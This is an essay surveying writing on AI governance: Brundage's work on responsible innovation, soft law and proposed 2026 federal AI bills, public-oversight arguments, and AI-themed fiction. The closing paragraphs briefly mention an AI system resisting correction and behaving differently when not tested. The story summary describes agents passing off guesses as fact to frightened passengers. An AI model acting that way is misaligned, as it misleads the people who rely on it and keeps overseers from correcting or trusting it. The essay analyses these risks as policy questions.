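Maynard told his CSPO audience that there was a gap between responsible innovation and what policymakers were calling "responsible AI". Miles Brundage had tried to close it in his doctoral dissertation at ASU, which Guston supervised. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used the four elements of responsible innovation to judge existing efforts to govern AI, and found all four wanting:

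- **Anticipation.** Energy policy has official statistics and an international climate panel that sets out what experts disagree about. AI had nothing comparable. A 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks, the basis of the later boom, only in passing.
- **Inclusion.** White House workshops on AI in 2016 consisted largely of lectures and questions. Brundage thought them less well designed than NASA's public deliberations on asteroids.
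- **Reflexivity.** In a survey, AI researchers tended to assume wrongly that their colleagues shared their views on how soon particular advances would come.
- **Responsiveness.** Most statements of principle were too general to change anyone's daily work, and developers could ignore the specific ones. British guidelines had said that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, yet one company presented its robot, Sophia, as a being with interests of its own.

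These judgements date from 2018 and 2019, but the framework has a more lasting difficulty, which is that many uses of AI are hard to foresee. Brundage classed AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because people can apply it in almost every part of the economy. Social scientists at Guston's centre could ask a laboratory developing a diagnostic device who would use it and for what. The developers of a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, cannot list its uses in the same way. When Brundage and his colleagues asked experts about malicious uses of AI, they identified faked media as a danger but missed pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted, which appeared while the team was still writing its report.

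Brundage still saw a use for anticipation. Developers can study what a system's basic abilities make possible, and governments can steer a general-purpose technology towards neglected needs. But he thought that responsible innovation had paid too little attention to the moment of publication. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, from smaller versions to larger ones, because of concern about misuse. Less than an hour after the company released the full version that November, a public website was offering it to anyone. A developer may therefore have little control over a model after publishing it. Brundage had helped to carry out the staged release that he was assessing.

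The other strain is competition, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model the next month. OpenAI exchanged views with other developers of language models and urged them to give one another notice before publication. Brundage found that scholars of responsible innovation had made little use of game theory to analyse such situations, and he asked which game AI developers were playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, both sides do best by cooperating, but a side that cooperates alone does badly, so each needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

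The answer matters for soft law because shared standards and open reporting can provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires, but a prisoner's dilemma usually needs penalties. Brundage leaned towards the stag hunt but said that his version was not yet quantitative, partly because nobody had the data. He also reported that his computer model of openness in AI research was never fully developed and that a 2017 scenario workshop ran out of time. He warned that such methods might entrench the power of a small group if only that group used them.

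### Soft law's record by December 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision that autumn, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The episode illustrates the weakness that Marchant and Wallach had conceded in the voluntary approach. A company can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself, and a government cannot enforce a promise that never had legal force.

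Some members of Congress now want a regulator with legal powers. The AI policy publication Transformer compared their three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest on standards, with no binding federal ones for safety. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, the moment Brundage had identified as critical.

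The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let a government regulator impose limits on how fast capabilities grow, whereas Marchant and Wallach had wanted their committee to influence the pace of a technology by persuasion.

Defenders of soft law can reply that none of the three proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Marchant and Wallach pointed out in 2015 that no agency was responsible for AI's potential risks, and eleven years later Congress was still discussing whether to create one. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Voluntary commitments can begin at once and cover some of the delay. Marchant and Wallach also wrote that government regulation "must still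 play an essential role", and their committee would have to consider it once voluntary measures had proved insufficient.

Another part of the reply is that Anthropic made its promise alone, whereas a coordinating committee would try to get competing companies to accept the same limit, so that none would fall behind the others by keeping to it. The committee could also use the bills in Congress as the threat its bargaining strategy requires.

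Marchant and Wallach make a good case for using soft law while Congress deliberates, but a weaker one for relying on it to restrain a company under competitive pressure. A joint promise would help if each developer wanted to hold back and only needed to know that the others would too. If a developer stood to gain by breaking the promise whatever the others did, there would need to be a penalty for breaking it. Marchant and Wallach also set no deadline or test for deciding that voluntary measures had failed, so an industry could put off legislation by offering one new code after another.

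## Public oversight, justice and fiction in the journal's writing on AI

Marchant and Wallach would give an industry the first chance to govern itself. Other contributors to *Issues* doubt that experts or companies can police themselves, and want the public to have a say in AI from the start. *Strategies to Govern AI Effectively*, a 2024 series by Marc Aidinoff, David Kaiser and colleagues, is the fullest statement of their case.

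The series came from the Academies' side of the partnership. In summer 2023 Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, invited just over two dozen experts to discuss AI and its spread through scientific research. She convened the group with the heads of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and of Sunnylands, a retreat in California; ASU was not a convener. The group met online in November 2023 and at Sunnylands in February 2024, according to *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). The conveners commissioned background papers, which their authors condensed for *Issues*.

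### Three precedents for AI

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, is the series' main argument against self-policing. Its first case is nuclear secrecy. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. When they refused, he persuaded some journals to register papers, so that their authors got credit, but delay publishing them until it seemed safe. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce in an American journal, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

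After the war, American law made categories of nuclear information secret by default. Officials used this secrecy against scientists who wanted civilian control, and the scientists' lawyers often could not see the relevant evidence. The Soviet Union still built its own bombs within a few years, with help from spies.

Aidinoff and Kaiser offer this history as a warning to people who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The lesson about publication applies well to AI, since a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing may alert its rivals. The rest of the history fits less well, because a bomb needed material from a few remote plants under a government monopoly, whereas companies develop AI and sell it to the public. The spying also complicates the lesson, because the stolen information helped the Soviet Union, so some of it was worth protecting. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some secrets were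 justified and object mainly to how far the secrecy went.

Their second case is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In the mid-1970s Paul Berg and other biologists called for a voluntary halt to the research, and most of their colleagues complied. Participants at a February 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. On the evening the government announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, while the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The resulting ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines, and residents won a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

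Scientists often cite Asilomar as a triumph of self-regulation, as Jamieson and colleagues do in the introduction to the book that contains the longer version of Aidinoff and Kaiser's paper. Aidinoff and Kaiser reply that the biologists' meeting was a small part of a much longer public negotiation. They add that Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which suggests that strict local rules did not drive researchers away. The rules may not have attracted them either, since Harvard and MIT were already there.

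The Cambridge board is their most hopeful case and the hardest to repeat with AI. Cambridge could inspect a laboratory within its boundaries, and the people most at risk lived nearby. A city can decide whether its own police use an AI system, but it has little power over a model that a company trains elsewhere and offers online. Public oversight of such a model needs a national or international body, and the Cambridge board shows little about how one would work.

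The third case is the polygraph, or lie detector. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried his version in 1921 while investigating a theft at a boarding house where 90 women lived. Newspapers loved it, but judges were warier, and a federal court soon held that scientific evidence must come from methods that scientists generally accept. That ruling kept the polygraph largely out of criminal trials, but employers went on using it. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million tests a year for hiring.

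Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that almost all performed very unevenly across demographic groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of West African men than of Eastern European men. American police forces buy such systems, which don't have to meet any standard, and there are several reports of wrongful arrests of Black men.

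The polygraph is the closest of the three precedents for unreliable AI in policing or hiring, but it is less useful for systems that are dangerous because they work well. Aidinoff and Kaiser also present it as a technology that escaped democratic control, but they leave out a 1988 law that barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. The omission weakens their description more than their argument, because restraining employers took legislation as well as scientists' criticism.

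The essay draws three principles from these cases: self-policing is not enough, oversight must include people outside the research community, and reviews must recur as a technology and its uses change. The evidence for the first is good, but the essay is much less specific about who should carry out the other two for AI, beyond giving civil-rights and other civic organisations an "empowered role".

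### Justice and power

Public oversight also needs a standard for judging what a technology does to people. Many proposals for AI ethics borrow one from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind American rules on research with human subjects. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* that this standard is too narrow because it concerns what an investigator does to a participant. A review board might approve a dozen cancer trials, each with a reasonable balance of risk and benefit, and miss that together they neglect disadvantaged patients. The Belmont rules also give little guidance to the executives, politicians and philanthropists who decide which research to fund.

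London finds the same defect in work on fair algorithms, which usually focuses on whether one system treats people equally by the norms of one setting. A school could treat all its pupils alike and still produce unequal results because housing discrimination has already affected their education.

London's alternative starts from the real freedom to form, pursue and revise a plan for one's own life, which he thinks everyone has an interest in, whatever their values. Justice requires a society's basic institutions, such as courts, schools, health services and employers, to secure that freedom equally. If AI weakens an institution's ability to do so, society should strengthen the institution. Where the market neglects a need, such as medical AI for patients whom the health system has served badly, governments should change the incentives. Someone other than the inventor can also be responsible,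 as in London's example of supporting workers who lose their jobs to a new machine.

This gives a clear reason to worry more about a biased bail algorithm than about a biased film recommendation. But London relies on the same institutions whose past unfairness he describes, and he does not explain who would make them act. His principle also does not settle cases where a system increases some people's freedom and reduces other people's. He calls the essay a sketch and refers readers to his book for the full theory.

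In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman, of the University of Michigan, argue that correcting biased data still leaves companies in charge of deciding which problems AI should solve. Their model is a project in Pittsburgh, where residents near a polluting factory had failed to interest officials because they lacked data. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon went to the residents' meetings and built a system that combined their reports of smells with video of the smokestacks and readings of wind and air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review the factory's compliance, and within a year the parent company announced that the factory would close.

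Parthasarathy and Katzman also want regulators to assess AI products before sale, just as American law requires environmental reviews of development projects. Assessors would audit the data and algorithms, study the setting where people would use the product, and pay members of marginalised groups to take part. Parthasarathy and Katzman would ban technologies that harm those groups disproportionately. New York offers a partial precedent: a state office found that even accurate facial recognition in schools would violate civil rights, and the state banned it.

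A published reply, *Considering "Community"*, supports them but points out that "community" remains vague. In Pittsburgh, residents shared a complaint about a known source of pollution, but the factory's workers, who stood to lose their jobs, were a community too. There is no such obvious group to consult about a language model with users around the world.

Of the series' authors, Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich comes closest to Marchant and Wallach's soft law. He counts ethical and technical standards among the tools of governance, as Jamieson and colleagues report, and asks for rules that leave room to learn and can work with one another. He also wants investment in the capacity to carry them out. Parthasarathy and Katzman's assessments would depend on such investment, because someone has to employ and train the assessors.

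A few months before the series, *Issues* printed 11 short essays under the heading "An AI Society" from a working group on AI and justice that the scholar Kate Crawford convened at the École Normale Supérieure in France. Jill Walker Rettberg (2024), in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, feared that models trained largely on American material would crowd out stories such as a Norwegian children's classic about thieves whom the townsfolk rehabilitate. Crawford and Jason Schultz described a crisis in copyright, and Lucy Suchman disputed the military's promise of precise AI targeting. Linnet Taylor argued that companies were experimenting on the public without the safeguards of medical research, while regulation left individuals responsible for their own safety. Karine Gentelet objected that regulators were planning for the harms they anticipated but had no way to hear about the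 harms people experienced. Other contributors wrote about public attention, the human choices behind training data, and how AI tests narrow the meaning of intelligence.

### Fiction as foresight

*Issues* also brings non-specialists into these arguments by publishing stories. The first, Gregory Benford's "Eagle", appeared in Spring 2014, two issues after the partnership with ASU began, and imagined how radical environmentalists might respond to a geoengineering project. The editors then held a contest and received 130 proposals. In *Science Fiction? Yes!*, Finneran admitted that he had ignored earlier suggestions to print science fiction. He judged the entries with Jason Lloyd and Sarewitz, and they chose five winners. Given the timing and Sarewitz's role, ASU is more likely to have influenced the fiction than the journal's older arguments about the social contract. Two of the contest's runners-up,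 which *Issues Science Fiction* lists as web exclusives, were about AI and powerful algorithms.

ASU was already working with fiction elsewhere. In 2011, Crow, who believes that science fiction can inspire new technology, spoke with the novelist Neal Stephenson at a Washington event run by Future Tense, a partnership of ASU, New America and the online magazine Slate. The conversation led Crow to issue a challenge, and Ed Finn was given the job of meeting it, according to ASU News' *ASU-Slate publication catches attention of Hollywood movie makers* (2023). Finn founded the university's Center for Science and the Imagination in 2012. The centre launched a fiction series at Future Tense in April 2016, according to its *Future Tense Project* page.

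The Future Tense Fiction series moved from Slate to *Issues* in 2024. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, from the Winter 2025 issue, Finn called the move a "homecoming" because the stories and the journal both explore the social effects of new knowledge. That shared interest does not explain why the series left Slate.

Finn describes science fiction as exploratory, much as Guston distinguishes foresight from prediction. A writer who puts an invention into a character's life has to decide who owns it, who pays for it and what happens when it breaks. The series pairs each story with an expert's response. Finn's best evidence that this helps is a remark by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who found in the first story a connection in robotics law he had never considered. *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario*, a reader's reply to Finn, notes that heads of government consulted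 the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson after he published a book on climate change. These examples show that experts and politicians take an interest in stories, but neither includes a policy that changed as a result.

Plausibility is as much of a problem for storytellers as it was for Guston's nanotechnology centre. At the online launch of the series in February 2025, Nick Diakopoulos said in the chat that he often met it when using written scenarios for "anticipatory governance" of AI. Guston was also there and asked where he had found the term, adding that he had "a vested interest", according to the transcript in *How Can Science Fiction Help Design Better Science and Tech Policies?*

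### "Mothering the Bay"

Deji Bryce Olukotun says in a note on his website that he turned a dinner discussion of deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, into the story *Mothering the Bay* (2025). It follows Luisa, a nursing assistant, and Simone, the ten-year-old she has just adopted, on a train under San Francisco Bay. Most passengers wear visors through which they consult personal AI agents. Small moth-shaped drones carry their own agents, and anyone who looks at one through a visor may get a personalised advertisement. Luisa sees her ideal man, and Simone sees a girl from her home town who tells her that her hair could be better.

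The train then stops violently and the network fails. One passenger's agent, running without a connection, attributes the stop to a bomb. Another puts the chance of a leak at 30 percent if there was a bomb. One man's agent recommends leaving the train if there is a leak, and he climbs down to the track and touches the electrified rail. In the quiet car, where agents are not allowed, a former city employee named Rose reasons from what people heard and smelled. A bang came before the brakes, there was dust but no smoke, and the emergency line was dead in every car. After a second tremor, she concludes that an earthquake stopped the train. Olukotun never confirms this, and the rescue at the end takes place in Luisa's imagination.

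The agents cause harm by presenting guesses as knowledge to frightened people who cannot check them. They can do this without rebelling or being especially intelligent. A regulator could ask whether an agent should have to disclose that it is offline, or who is liable when someone follows its advice. The story itself favours relying on a person's own judgement. Luisa regrets that the foster-care system kept Simone away from AI instead of teaching her how agents work.

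Babe Liberman of the education organisation Digital Promise develops that idea in her response, *The Awareness Imperative*. She wants schools to teach "intellectual proprioception", the ability to notice when one is thinking independently and when relying on AI. Pupils might answer a question about the New Deal alone, compare their answer with a chatbot's, and record which ideas were their own. Liberman used the chatbot Claude while writing the essay to observe the same thing in herself.

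These exercises cost little, and a teacher could start them tomorrow. They would have done little for the passengers, who also had no working emergency line and got no announcement from the railway. Linnet Taylor's complaint about leaving individuals responsible for AI safety applies here too, because education can help people question an agent but cannot make the company that sells it more careful.

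### What a study of stories can show

Finn and his colleagues have also studied AI fiction systematically. The Center for Science and the Imagination and New America's Open Technology Institute launched the AI Policy Futures project in November 2018 with support from the Hewlett Foundation, according to the centre's project page. They complained in New America's launch announcement (2018) that public debate kept recycling the hopes and fears of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. The researchers built a taxonomy of how contemporary science fiction depicts AI to see whether its writers offered policymakers anything better.

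Finn reports that the stories mostly left unclear what agency their AI systems had, where the systems' operations began and ended, and who owned or controlled them. He concludes that nobody knows what AI is, even in fiction, where the author can decide.

The finding is useful as a list of neglected questions, and ownership and control are questions for a regulator. But it provides little evidence about real AI systems, because an author may leave a machine mysterious to make a better story. It also doesn't show that vague fiction leads to vague policy. To show that, researchers would have to trace particular stories into the decisions of particular officials, or compare officials who had read them with others who had not. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk could enter policymaking and narrow the range of options. If so, Finn's more hopeful stories could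 also narrow it.

### Where the essays came from

Finn's essay, Olukotun's story and Liberman's response are among the journal's main AI pieces of 2025. By November 2026 the series' *All Stories* page also listed "Deficiency Agent", about a glitchy combat AI, and a response to it, "The Algorithmic Fog of War". Another story, "What Would Akanda Do?", is about an actor who licenses his likeness and finds it has become a tool of repression.

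| Work | Authors' affiliation | Origin | Anticipatory ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidinoff and Kaiser | Historians, one at MIT | Academy of Sciences and Sunnylands retreat | Shared theme: public review |
| London | Carnegie Mellon | Same retreat | Shared theme: effects on society |
| Parthasarathy and Katzman | University of Michigan | Same retreat | Shared theme: assessment before sale |
| Gasser | Technical University of Munich | Same retreat | Shared theme: room to learn |
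| "An AI Society" | 14 authors, mostly at universities outside the US | École Normale Supérieure working group | Shared theme: citizens' participation |
| Finn | ASU | ASU's imagination centre | Explicit: "anticipatory capacities" |
| Olukotun | Novelist at a sound technology company | ASU fiction series and Berkeley dinner | Shared theme: an imagined future |
| Liberman | Digital Promise | Same series and dinner | Shared theme: preparing users |

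Only Finn is at ASU, and only he writes explicitly about building a capacity to anticipate. Aidinoff and Kaiser come close to rejecting the idea when they say that scientists have never been good at foreseeing the social and political effects of their inventions. They propose repeated review with the public involved, which still resembles Guston's approach.

None of this writing gives much attention to loss of control over advanced AI, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. In "An AI Society", Emmanuel Didier discusses the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments and the disagreement between the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun about the danger. He concludes that both views lead to oversight of the companies. Finn allows that killer robots and godlike machines may "loom on the horizon" but thinks they distract people from what is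 immediately ahead. Olukotun mentions that some of the moths are independent and evolving, then treats them as a nuisance on the daily commute.

Mike Ananny, also in "An AI Society", urges readers to reject technologists' claim that AI is both an existential threat and a problem that only they can manage. These are separate claims, and someone who believes the first has an especially strong reason to deny the second. Aidinoff and Kaiser's case against self-policing would apply to an existential threat as much as to facial recognition. But inspecting advanced AI would be harder than checking a laboratory's containment, as Cambridge could, because an inspector would have to find out whether a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That would take specialists with access to the models, and the public would need a way to hold those specialists to account too.
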